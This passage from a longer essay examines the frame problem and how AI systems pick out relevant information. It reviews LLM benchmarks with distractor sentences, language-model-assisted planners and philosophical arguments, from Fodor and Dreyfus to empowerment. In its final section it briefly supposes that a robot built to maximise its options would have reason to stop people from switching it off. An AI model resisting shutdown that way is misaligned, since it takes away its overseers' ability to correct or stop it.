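Choosing among listed items is like pruning a list of facts, as planners do. Thinking of an unlisted item is more like option generation in people, where what has usually been worthwhile comes to mind first. A language model will probably first produce whatever people tend to write about in similar situations. That should work well for bombs, which people describe as dangerous, and less well for a hazard that nobody has described. A model could be good at choosing among listed items and bad at thinking of unlisted ones, so a test of one ability is weak evidence of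 the other.

### A benchmark for the frame problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether models can pick out the relevant facts in a situation. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and lists ten facts about the city, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, flashing windows in a distant building, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays, and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum, which makes the train delays relevant.

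Oka gave this prompt to 12 models, one of them in two versions, five times each and without worked examples. ChatGPT-4o, one of the models tested, scored all the answers on six criteria worth ten points each. Only one criterion was about selecting relevant information. The others included logical consistency and clarity.

| Model | Average total (out of 60) | Average for selecting information (out of 10) |
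|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 9.2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 7.4 |

The small models that Oka ran on a rented server did much worse, with totals between 0 and 28. Training to follow instructions raised one Llama model's average from 5.4 to 27.8 but did not improve a smaller Llama's. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring enough ability to give meaningful and stable answers to the frame problem.

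The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. ChatGPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, although Oka hid the models' names. There was no answer key, and there were no human answers for comparison. Oka reports that the full and compressed versions of a model called Phi-3 gave superficially identical answers, yet one scored 28 and the other 19. ChatGPT-4o criticised its own answers for wavering over the flashing windows, but a sensible person might waver too, since flashing windows could mean a fire or a party.

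The scenario is Oka's own, so a model could not do well just by recalling Dennett's much-reprinted fable. But people write a lot about road closures and train delays, and Oka did not check how much similar text the models were trained on. Oka also made the task easier than the robot's by listing all ten facts in the prompt and telling the model that some can be ignored.

### Keeping track of what changes

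The equivalent of the narrow frame problem for language models is whether they can keep track of what an action leaves unchanged. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tests this on three sets of questions about simple worlds of blocks, trucks and crates. A typical question describes the initial state, gives a series of up to 19 actions, and asks whether certain facts are true at the end.

In Wu and Liu's method, ProRAC, a language model first extracts the initial state, the actions and the question. Then, in a separate request for each action, the model receives the current state and a description of what actions require and do, and returns the new state. Finally, it answers the question from the final state. On questions about the effects of actions in one transport world, ProRAC raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.5 to 91.3 per cent. In another world, where the initial state lists every connection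 between locations, GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the whole state fell from 80 to 53 per cent. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list made the relevant information hard to extract.

They also read through the wrong answers, both from ProRAC and from ordinary prompting, and matched common errors to three classical problems:

| Error | Problem that Wu and Liu match it to |
|---|---|
| Objects unrelated to the action change, or related ones don't | frame problem |
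| After a block is lifted off another, the model doesn't record that the lower block is now clear | ramification problem |
| The model overlooks that an action's preconditions are satisfied, or adds preconditions of its own | qualification problem |

Wu and Liu don't say how often each error occurred. The resemblance to the classical problems is also looser than the table suggests. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to avoid writing down everything that stays the same, but ProRAC makes the model write it all down after every action. In the wagon task, the safe plan has three actions and changes four facts, so the model would have to copy the other 20 entries correctly. If it got each one right 99 per cent of the time, it would make at least one mistake in 18 per cent of attempts. A STRIPS planner never makes this mistake, because it leaves a fact unchanged unless an action lists it.

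The prompt listed every precondition for an action, but the models, especially GPT-4o-mini, added others. This is rather like McCarthy's puzzle-solver, who worried that the boat might leak. An added precondition might be sensible in ordinary life, but in a puzzle it makes a possible action seem impossible.

### Sentences that don't matter

Researchers have tested language models more directly by adding irrelevant sentences to problems. An early test, GSM-IC, added them to primary-school arithmetic. The sentences were plausible and often led models into mistakes, according to *GSM-SEM* (2026). A later test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that seems to affect the calculation but doesn't.

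Suppose a language model is given a problem in which a robot moved 12 boxes on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and it has to find the total. Adding "three of which were smaller than the rest" doesn't change the answer, 27, but the model may subtract three. The cause could be the extra text itself, the extra number, or wording that seems to require subtraction.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these explanations. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest misleading clauses, and wrote filler clauses that used the same numbers harmlessly, as a phrase like "on floor three" would. Filler without any digits made no detectable difference to accuracy. Filler with the numbers lowered it by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and by 5.2 when they reasoned step by step. The misleading clauses lowered it by roughly ten points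 in both cases, so the largest errors came from how the models interpreted the clause.

One likely reason is that school problems rarely include a number that the answer doesn't need. Readers of McCarthy's river puzzle assume by convention that there is no bridge, and a similar convention leads them to expect that every number in an arithmetic problem has a use. A model that has learned this convention will make mistakes on these tests, even though the convention holds in most textbooks. Such a model can still recognise irrelevance in some settings, since Claude Opus 4.7 could write irrelevant clauses when asked.

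Losses were larger on problems in Bangla. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added two irrelevant details, each with one number, to problems for pupils in grades 6 to 8. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20 per cent. In *DAGGER* (2026), distractors reduced the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent on one set of problems. The most harmful distractors gave quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the problem, such as the number of apples a girl's brother has when the question is about hers.

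In *DAGGER*, models that reason at length before answering did better than standard models, but they still lost between 14 and 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. As with the agents that overthink, the extra reasoning takes time, which a robot dealing with a bomb may not have.

These tests distract the model with a sentence or two. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses whole documents, which a language model writes to match a problem's topic and style without changing its answer. This is closer to an agent's actual work, where most of the files it opens are on the right subject but don't help.

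### Filtering for a planner

A language model can translate a problem into a formal task and leave the planning to a conventional planner. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three models puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. None of the models got more than 20 per cent right with 30 blocks when they wrote the plans directly, but Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes even with 100 blocks when it only translated the puzzles for a planner.

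Translation still requires the model to include the right facts. With 100 blocks, an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder, got only 30 per cent of the tasks right. Its translations often added initial facts that weren't in the puzzle or left out parts of the goal. Giving it one sentence at a time raised this to 100 per cent. But each sentence in the puzzles corresponded to a line of the formal task, so whoever wrote them had already selected the relevant facts and left the model little or nothing irrelevant to exclude.

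In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to narrow a planner's search. Their program splits a task into smaller goals and gives each to the planner Fast Downward. If the planner can't solve one in time, the program uses DeepSeek-R1 in one of two ways. In LLM4Inspire, the model chooses the next action from a list of those currently possible. In LLM4Predict, it suggests a few facts that should be true partway through the plan, and the planner searches for a way to reach them and then the goal.

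A good halfway point can save an enormous amount of work. With ten actions to choose from at each step, it can turn a twenty-step search of three million years into two ten-step searches of under three hours each. The table shows how many tasks each method solved:

| Method | Blocks (50) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery (30) | Total (144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward alone | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 | 63 |
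| With splitting, no language model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 | 112 |
| LLM4Inspire | 37 | 42 | 17 | 15 | 111 |
| LLM4Predict | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 | 125 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 35 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 52 |

Most of the improvement over Fast Downward came from splitting the task, which requires no language model. Choosing actions one at a time added nothing overall and was slightly worse than splitting alone on the blocks tasks. Suggesting halfway points solved 13 more tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because Yu and colleagues ran Fast Downward in a mode that looks for the best plan and didn't count the language model's time towards the three-minute limit.

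The Mystery tasks involve moving cargo with limited fuel, but random words replace the names of the objects, actions and facts. A conventional planner doesn't depend on the names, so the change doesn't affect it. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the 30 tasks on their own, and DeepSeek-R1's suggestions didn't help the planner solve any additional tasks. The models seem to have relied on learned information about what trucks and cargo usually do, which they couldn't apply without the familiar names.

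### When the filter drops something

A household robot has information on every book, lamp and sink in the house but needs only a few of them for each job. *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) stores this information as a graph, in which a link might record that the red pen is on Jerry's shelf. A language model turns each request into a small sketch of the objects involved and their relationships. The program then searches the graph for the best match and passes only the facts about the matching objects to a planner.

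The test took place in a simulated house where people kept moving things. A version that gave the language model the whole graph whenever something changed recorded 71.5 per cent of the changes correctly and planned successfully for 72.5 per cent of tasks. With retrieval and a check for invalid records, these figures rose to 98 and 90 per cent. Successful planning was also 12.5 times as fast on average, including the time for retrieval. But a robot that was never told about any changes still planned successfully 67.5 per cent of the time, so many of the tasks didn't depend on the changes. Much of the gain in planning success probably came from keeping more accurate records, not from giving the planner less to consider.

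The remaining failures usually happened because the retrieval step left out something the robot needed. Such an omission can do more harm than a gap in the robot's knowledge, because planning languages of this kind treat any fact missing from the initial state as false. If the filter passes on every initial fact in the wagon task except "the bomb is on the wagon", the planner will treat the bomb as off the wagon. It will then predict that R1's plan, to unlock the door and pull the wagon out, leaves the bomb in the room.

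Checking the plan against the full graph would reveal the mistake, as Silver and colleagues' check does for their pruned tasks. But that check can't help if the full graph also leaves out the bomb. Agarwal and colleagues found a related weakness in a second simulated house, where the robot had to carry out the tasks and depended on people for much of the information it needed. When it relied on what it could see, it succeeded in 0 to 15 per cent of attempts at four of the five kinds of task. When people also told it what had changed, it succeeded in 65 to 90 per cent.

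### Simplifying for a stated purpose

Language models can also simplify the description of a whole family of tasks. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o a formal description of the tasks and a purpose for the simplification, written in English. In one example, the description covers booking hotel rooms by type and view, and the purpose is to leave out the view. GPT-4o should remove the view from every fact and action that mentions it, and keep the rest. If the purpose is to leave out the room type instead, GPT-4o should also remove the action that changes it.

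When GPT-4o only had to drop details, experts judged between 97 and 100 per cent of the required changes correct. It was less reliable when it had to merge actions, such as combining "enter username" and "enter password" into "log in". Scores ranged from 48 to 100 per cent for sequences like that, and from 44 to 70 per cent when there were several alternative sequences to merge. Banihashemi and colleagues did not formally verify that plans made with the simplified versions would work in the original ones.

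This is useful because removing the view of a hotel room by hand is tedious. But the person who wrote the purpose had already decided that the view didn't matter, and GPT-4o worked out what followed from that decision.

### Solved in practice, or borrowed

The progress of language models could suggest that they have solved the relevance problem in practice. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks.

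An agent can't finish a 16-hour programming task if it considers every consequence of every command. It has to choose which files to open, which error messages to follow up and which to ignore, without a designer's list of what is relevant to that task. On this view, the agent meets Dennett's standard of being reliable but not foolproof, and it doesn't matter whether anyone can explain how it picks out what is relevant, since nobody can fully explain how people do it either.

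This is a strong argument against the view that machines would always get stuck outside the door like R2D1, but a weaker one against the possibility that they will fail like R1, by overlooking something. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and the horizon doesn't show how many of those failures come from overlooking something. A model can also make this mistake and still pass, because a test of whether a program works won't detect damage that nobody thought to test for.

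The other reading is that language models learn human judgements of relevance from text and fail where text gives no guidance. The Mystery results fit this well, and so do the errors with misleading numbers, where following the usual convention leads to the wrong answer. On this view, agents do well at programming because people have written so much about which files, settings and errors matter. A robot in an unfamiliar kind of factory would have much less writing to draw on.

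But borrowing isn't in itself a defect, since most people also learn that bombs are dangerous from others rather than by experiment. The borrowed-judgement reading is a serious objection only if people can go beyond what others have told them in situations where the models can't. The Mystery results don't establish this, because Yu and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, who might also struggle to plan a delivery described in random words.

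A better experiment would keep the task the same but vary how much the robot can rely on what it learned from human text. In one version, the object on the wagon would be a bomb. In another, it would be a grey disc that ruins batteries when it leaves the room. No text mentions this rule, but the robot could discover it from a few harmless trials. The room would also contain a red canister marked with a skull, which does nothing. Some robots would be told that the object is on the wagon, and others would have to look. People would do the same tasks, and the researchers would record any damage as well as whether the battery came out.

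If the agents' performance dropped no more than people's when the disc replaced the bomb, it would be hard to argue that they only repeat human judgements. If they did much worse than people, especially by guarding against the canister and ignoring the disc, that view would be right about the cases that matter most. Comparing the robots that were told about the object with those that had to look would show whether the difficulty is in weighing a known fact or in thinking to check for it.

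## Can relevance be specified without a person supplying it?

The grey disc in that experiment would test whether a robot can discover for itself that something matters. But people would still have given the robot a lot, including its sensors, its set of actions and the goal of saving the battery.

"Without a person" could mean without someone to choose the vocabulary in which a machine describes the world, set its goal or reward, label examples, or write the text it learns from. A STRIPS planner needs the vocabulary and the goal but no labels or text. MuZero learned Atari games from the screen, so nobody had to list the facts, but its designers gave it the score as a reward. A JEPA can be trained without any of these four kinds of help, though it then keeps what is predictable, which may not be relevant.

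Animals show that relevance can arise without a person specifying it, since nobody taught anteaters to ignore individual ants. So an argument that machines can't manage this has to explain why they can't do what natural selection did, or show that a person always specifies what is relevant at some point.

### If anything can bear on anything

Jerry Fodor claims that any belief can be relevant to any other, given the right background beliefs. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) explains this with an example in which the result of tonight's football match is relevant to whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, because his team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins. Similarly, for someone superstitious enough, an itch in the left hand can be relevant to a promotion.

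Some parts of the mind escape this problem because they can consult very little information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the visual system can't use the measurement. General reasoning can draw on any belief, and Fodor thought it therefore couldn't be computation. He argued that a computer works on the form of each sentence in its memory, while the relevance of a sentence depends on everything else the thinker believes. To be sure of judging relevance correctly, a computer might have to consult all its beliefs, and people don't have time to do that.

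The conclusion about the beer depends on three beliefs together (the result, the friend's team and his drinking), and a robot with 1,000 beliefs has 166,167,000 sets of three. Any belief could matter, but a program doesn't have to check every one each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", among billions, in a fraction of a second. But it adds that someone has to realise that bananas and mandolins are the things to search for.

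Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars addressed part of this problem in a 2005 reply to Fodor. They used global workspace theory, Baars's account of the mind as many specialised processes working in parallel. The processes compete for access to a shared workspace, and the winner sends its message to all the others, which respond and compete again. No central process has to search all of the system's knowledge.

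Suppose the robot has 1,000 specialists, and one of them puts "pull the wagon out" into the workspace. Each specialist takes a second to check whether this touches its own subject. Checking one after another would take more than 16 minutes, but checking in parallel takes a second. The specialist for bombs responds strongly, wins, and broadcasts that there is a bomb on the wagon. The specialist for lifting can then respond to that. The beer example would work the same way. The match result brings up the friend's team, which brings up his drinking, which brings up the fridge, without a search through sets of three.

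This is a good answer to the charge that a computer could never consult so much knowledge in time, but it depends on each specialist responding with about the right strength. Cognition and Culture's *A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance* raises this difficulty for a related theory, which must explain how a mind can tell which of two inferences will have the greater effect before it has processed them. One answer comes from classifier systems, programs made of competing rules, which use a rule's past record as a proxy for its current relevance. Experience then sets the strengths, but a specialist with no record of success, such as one for grey discs, may respond too weakly to have any effect.

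Carruthers's *On Fodor's Problem* proposes another way to connect specialists, using natural-language sentences to combine their outputs and a creative sentence generator to supply new suppositions. This would help with thoughts that no specialist could produce alone, but the generator would have to produce the suppositions worth considering.

### A fast search and a useful one

Chow thinks that replies to Fodor often answer the easier question of how a system can limit what it considers so that it finishes in time, rather than the harder question of how it comes to consider mostly the right things. A person who consulted only the top three items on their grocery list before every decision would always finish quickly but would hardly ever learn anything useful. According to Chow, the success of real programs doesn't settle the harder question either, because their programmers had already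 worked out what was relevant to the task.

One reply is that people don't solve the problem of relevance either. Beginners at chess overlook consequences that they have all the information to foresee. Chow goes further and concludes that people don't know, in general, what is objectively relevant to what, and mostly don't try to. The way objects fall on Earth was relevant to the motion of the planets long before Newton discovered the connection, but no ordinary person, however clever, could have seen it at a glance. So a machine's failure to identify what is relevant is no evidence that minds aren't computers.

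Pointing out people's mistakes about relevance doesn't explain how they do as well as they do. Chow attributes their success to well-organised knowledge. Suppose you want *The Hound of the Baskervilles* from a bookcase of 1,000 books. If the books are in random order, you will look at about 500 on average. If they are in order of author, you can keep halving the range and find it in about ten looks. How well a simple search works depends on how someone arranged the shelves.

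The order also makes some questions easier to answer than others. Shelving by author doesn't help anyone find every novel with a dangerous dog in it, so an arrangement is useful only if it suits the questions that later come up. Chow says the mind is "somehow" arranged as it is, but doesn't explain how. A person arranges a bookcase, but evolution and experience arranged human memory, and training arranges the inside of a neural network. His explanation therefore doesn't require a person, as long as past questions were similar enough to the next one.

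### Fridgeons, grue and the ugly duckling

Fodor's example of "fridgeons" was meant to show that even default persistence, the assumption that most things stay the same, needs a judgement of relevance. A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is easy to write concisely in logic, but Fodor wanted to know what justifies leaving fridgeons out of the facts we count when we say that most things don't change.

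The wagon task can be spoiled in the same way. We can call the walls "evenwhite" if they are white after an even number of the robot's actions or not white after an odd number. If the robot lifts the bomb without touching the walls, they stop being evenwhite, but if it paints them red, they stay evenwhite. If we redefine all eight facts this way, the 32 pairings in which nothing changed become changes, and the eight changes become non-changes. A robot that counts its actions can translate between the two vocabularies without losing information, but the rule that things stay the same is right four times in five in the original vocabulary and only one time in five in the new one.

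This is close to an older puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

An engineer may not need the metaphysical principle that Fodor asked for. A program can count the exceptions each vocabulary requires, so it could reject the evenwhite vocabulary, which requires 32 rather than eight, without being told to. Counting exceptions isn't enough, though, because a vocabulary with no facts in it has the fewest. JEPA designers have to prevent this collapse. The vocabulary must also be good enough to predict something, and a person usually decides what it should predict.

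Satosi Watanabe proved a more general result in the 1960s, the ugly duckling theorem. If every property counts equally, any two different things are as alike as any other two, so the ugly duckling is as much like a swan as another swan is. It is easy to check with a black bomb, a white bomb and a white teapot:

| Property | Black bomb | White bomb | White teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| explosive and not explosive | no | no | no |
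| not white | yes | no | no |
| explosive and white | no | yes | no |
| not explosive | no | no | yes |
| explosive | yes | yes | no |
| white | no | yes | yes |
| explosive or white, but not both | yes | no | yes |
| explosive or white | yes | yes | yes |

There are only eight ways to sort three things into those that have a property and those that don't, one per row. The two bombs share two properties, "explosive" and "explosive or white". Each bomb also shares two properties with the teapot. With $n$ things, any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, because a property they share can either include or leave out each of the other $n-2$ things.

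"Explosive or white, but not both" is longer than "explosive" only because we started with the terms "explosive" and "white", so its length doesn't show that it isn't a real property. Suppose we start instead with "white" and "odd", where "odd" means what "explosive or white, but not both" meant before. Then "explosive" needs the longer definition, because a thing is explosive exactly when it is white or odd, but not both.

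So a robot can't work out from logic alone that the bombs belong together. It has to give some properties more weight than others. The theorem doesn't require a person to set those weights, though. The robot can also learn them from reward, as long as some outcomes count as better than others.

### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, thought that rules for relevance could never get started, because recognising each context depends on having already recognised a wider one. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a computer interpreting a picture. The computer can take two dots for eyes only if it has already recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have picked out the shape and the hair from the shadows, which it can do only if it has identified the picture as, say, a domestic scene, where faces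 are likely. But it must also recognise that scene by its relevant features, such as the people and not the clouds.

Rules of thumb have the same problem. If a robot uses one to decide what is relevant, it needs a way to decide which rule is relevant, and then a way to make that decision too. Wheeler adds that a blanket restriction, such as a limited memory, doesn't help, because there is no reason to expect the things it makes the robot ignore to be the irrelevant ones.

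Dreyfus's example assumes that recognition goes in order, with the context first. It needn't. Suppose one patch of a picture in ten contains a face, and that two dots side by side appear in 90 per cent of faces and 10 per cent of other patches. Finding the dots raises the chance of a face from 10 per cent to 50. If a curved line below them appears in 80 per cent of faces and 10 per cent of other patches, the chance rises to 89 per cent. Now the dots are probably eyes and the patch is probably a face, and the program settled both at once, without first knowing what kind of scene it was in. (The sum treats the dots and the line as independent clues.)

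Chow makes a similar reply about rules of thumb. A few simple cues can trigger a rule directly, or the rule can be built into the way the system works, so the system doesn't have to choose it. The system will sometimes use a rule at the wrong moment, but so do people. As with deciding when to stop thinking, a system at some point just has to respond, and a computer can do that as well as an animal can.

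An image model can learn the rest (the dots, the curved line and the percentages) from unlabelled photographs, but people chose what to photograph, and they photographed faces more often than bare walls.

Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress through skill. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, he argued that a skilled person enters a situation with "a readiness to deal with what normally shows up" there, and never meets a collection of neutral facts to sort. Wheeler gives the example of a driver with a flat tyre, who sees something that has gone wrong with the journey, not a lump of rubber with a certain mass. Storing all this as facts would be endless, because each tool is connected to others. Wheeler's computer is for writing papers, which is part of being an academic, but it is also for games, which connect it to arguments with his son about screen time, and those in turn to football boots.

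In a simpler case, an animal's body filters out some of what is irrelevant. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards his song. Sound reaches each of her eardrums from outside and also through a tube inside her body, which gives her a clear direction only for sounds near the right pitch. Unlike R2D1, she doesn't need to identify irrelevant things in order to dismiss them, because other noises don't steer her. Barbara Webb built robots in the 1990s that found their way to a cricket's song on similar principles.

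But Wheeler distinguishes acting fluently within a context from adapting to new contexts, when nobody can say in advance how many there will be. He thinks special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's ears may handle the first, but that the second requires systems whose parts continuously influence one another, so that they can reorganise as things change. He offers this only as the beginnings of a solution. Dreyfus said that Rodney Brooks's robots, which inspired this line of thinking, "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. Somebody chose those features, just as Webb designed the ears of her robots, whereas the cricket's ears came from natural selection.

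### What matters to something that can die

Another answer starts from the fact that animals have something to lose. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that problems throughout cognitive science involve explaining relevance realization, their term for how a mind picks out what is relevant. In a lecture, *Episode 30*, Vervaeke says there can't be a scientific theory of relevance itself, because relevant things have too little in common to generalise about. He says there can be a theory of how relevance comes about, just as Darwin explained how organisms become fit without listing what makes an organism fit.

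The 2012 account is economic. An agent commits limited resources to competing goals, and opposing strategies also compete: explore or exploit, focus or spread out, be efficient or be resilient. At the door, an urge to look again at the wagon would compete with an urge to go in, and the balance would shift as the fuse burned down. A computer seems able to do all of this. Timothy Lillicrap went on to work on both MuZero and Dreamer.

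Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, think that specifying relevance without a person supplying it is out of reach. Vervaeke is a co-author, but they regard his earlier account as too computational and say it takes the agent's goals for granted. On their view, goals begin with a living cell's need to keep making itself. The cell builds the enzymes that run the reactions that build the enzymes, and it dies if this stops. So some things are good for it and others bad, whether or not it has a mind. A bacterium swims toward sugar and away from toxins, and it has conflicting goals when it meets both at once.

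What is relevant depends on both the creature and its surroundings. To a paramecium, water is as thick as syrup, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness but needs a streamlined body. Even a complete description of the water wouldn't tell you which of its properties matter unless you also knew which animal was swimming in it.

Prediction has been a popular alternative. Predictive processing is a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its input and gives more weight to signals it considers reliable, and some researchers have suggested that relevance is this weighting. *Framing the predictive mind*, which criticizes the theory, discusses that suggestion as one of the replies to its criticisms. Jaeger and colleagues object that it doesn't explain how the brain comes to track some signals and not others. *What active inference still can't do* (2025)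 goes further and concludes that active inference, a version of the theory that also covers action, has failed to resolve the problem of relevance, as has every other framework in cognitive science.

### From no definition to no algorithm

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that picking out what is relevant "cannot be an algorithmic process". They argue that an algorithm works inside a world that someone has already defined with a fixed set of symbols, and that the real world has no such set. The features that might matter to an organism can't be listed in advance, may be infinite in number, and have no property in common. Any computation used to narrow them down would itself have to be narrowed down, which is the regress again. They compare this to Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich formal system of mathematics leaves some truths unproved.

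Even if relevance has no general definition, it doesn't follow that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues' own comparison with evolution counts against that inference. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment, but a program can still run a process of selection. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory with occasional errors, and the system deleted old ones to make room. Ray gave them no score to maximise. Some evolved into parasites, which had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Nobody had defined what would be useful to a parasite. Jaeger and colleagues could rightly answer that Ray had defined the instructions that every program was made of, and that Tierra could never step outside them, but that objection concerns the fixed set of instructions rather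 than the lack of a general definition of relevance.

An infinite world doesn't require an infinite procedure either. A robot with ten yes-or-no sensors that takes three readings before it acts can receive $2^{30}$ different series of readings, or about a billion. For each series, some action does at least as well on average as any other, and a table of those actions would be an algorithm. The robot can respond to the world only through these readings, however much the world contains. Human senses are far finer, but their precision and the length of a human life are also finite. The table proves that a suitable algorithm exists but doesn't help find one, which was R1's difficulty. It also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same. Living things evolve new ones, which may well make the future of evolution impossible to list in advance, but a robot's sensors and actions don't change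 while it decides what to do.

Jaeger and colleagues also argue from the way the parts of a cell produce one another. They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed to have proved that no program can completely capture a system organised like this. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho disputed his proof in 2006. Programs can handle circularity itself. Bisimulation, for example, has a circular definition, and a program can compute it by repeated refinement. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish this kind of feedback from parts that bring each other into existence, but it isn't clear why a robot would need the second kind to notice a bomb.

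The argument also depends heavily on the word "completely". They accept that a program can approximate what organisms do, and insist only that it will always leave something out, but organisms leave things out too. If a program could approximate a competent person's sense of what matters, that would be enough for Dennett's robot.

Their point about goals is much better. If nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing is relevant to it, and in every machine described so far, a person decided what was good. But this concerns where the goal comes from, not whether a computer can pursue it. A designer could build a robot that has to stay charged and intact to keep working. The bomb would matter to that robot immediately, but its owner's vase would not. A robot with its own goals would use them to decide what is irrelevant, and people might object to what it ignores.

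### Keeping options open

One proposal tries to get a standard of value out of the agent's situation alone, with no reward, labels or text. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv suggested that an agent should prefer states in which its actions can make the most difference to what it senses afterwards. They called this quantity empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s)$$

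Here $s$ is the present state, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions and $S_n$ is what its sensors register after them. $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much someone could learn about the actions from the result. The agent takes the highest value that any probability distribution over its actions would give. If the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

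An agent that can step in four directions or stay put has five possible outcomes in the middle of an empty floor, so its one-step empowerment there is 2.32 bits. In a corner it has three possible outcomes, which gives 1.58 bits, and locked in a cupboard it has one, which gives zero bits. Unreliable actions contribute less. If each of two buttons lights its own lamp 90 per cent of the time and the other lamp otherwise, the buttons give 0.53 bits instead of 1. A slot machine with a thousand random results gives zero bits, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent does. For the same reason, flickering lamps add nothing to empowerment, and the agent needs no training to exclude them.

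Klyubin's group showed in a grid world that an agent's empowerment can be higher near a box if the agent can push the box and sense where it is, even though nobody had told the agent that boxes were interesting. In 2011 Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone used empowerment to make a simulated pendulum swing up and balance. They hadn't given it the goal of standing upright, but a pendulum has more possible futures in that position than hanging down.

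In the wagon task, with one step of lookahead and assuming that an impossible action has no effect, the numbers are:

| State | Different outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 2 | 1 bit |
| Door unlocked, bomb on the wagon, walls white | 4 | 2 bits |
| Same, but with the bomb lifted off | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Same, but with the walls painted | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Wagon out, bomb left in the room | 2 | 1 bit |
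| Wagon out, bomb aboard | 2 | 1 bit |
| Wagon out, bomb aboard, if the description says the explosion destroys the robot | 1 | 0 |

The last row is encouraging because once the robot knows what the explosion would do, it has a reason to avoid R1's plan, even though nobody mentioned the bomb in a goal or penalised it in a reward. The other rows are less encouraging. The robot unlocks the door, which gives it 2 bits, but every other action would permanently remove an option, so it then does nothing and stays outside the room while the fuse burns, as R2D1 did.

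Looking further ahead would help. Running out of power would leave the robot with no empowerment, so a robot that could foresee this would have a reason to fetch the battery. But the designer has to choose how far ahead the robot looks. If the bomb goes off five steps after the wagon leaves the room, a robot that looks one step ahead scores R1's plan at 1 bit, the same as the safe plan. With five actions available at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 9,765,625 sequences. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende found a way to approximate the calculation with neural networks in 2015.

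The designer also chooses the actions and the sensors, which strongly affect empowerment. If the robot had 99 colours of paint besides white and a camera that could tell them apart, its empowerment at the unlocked door would rise from 2 bits to 6.67. If it then lost the ability to move the bomb or the wagon, it would still have 6.64 bits. With a camera that sees no colour, painting would contribute nothing. Empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight, which is the assumption behind the ugly duckling theorem, so the designer determines how much the walls matter by choosing the camera.

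Treating options as good is also a designer's choice, and it can have unwelcome effects. A robot built to keep its options open has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani proposed that robots should protect the empowerment of the people around them as well as their own. Such a robot might spare the vase, since its owner can do more with an intact vase than with a broken one. But its designers would first have to tell it which thing in the room is the owner and what the owner can do.
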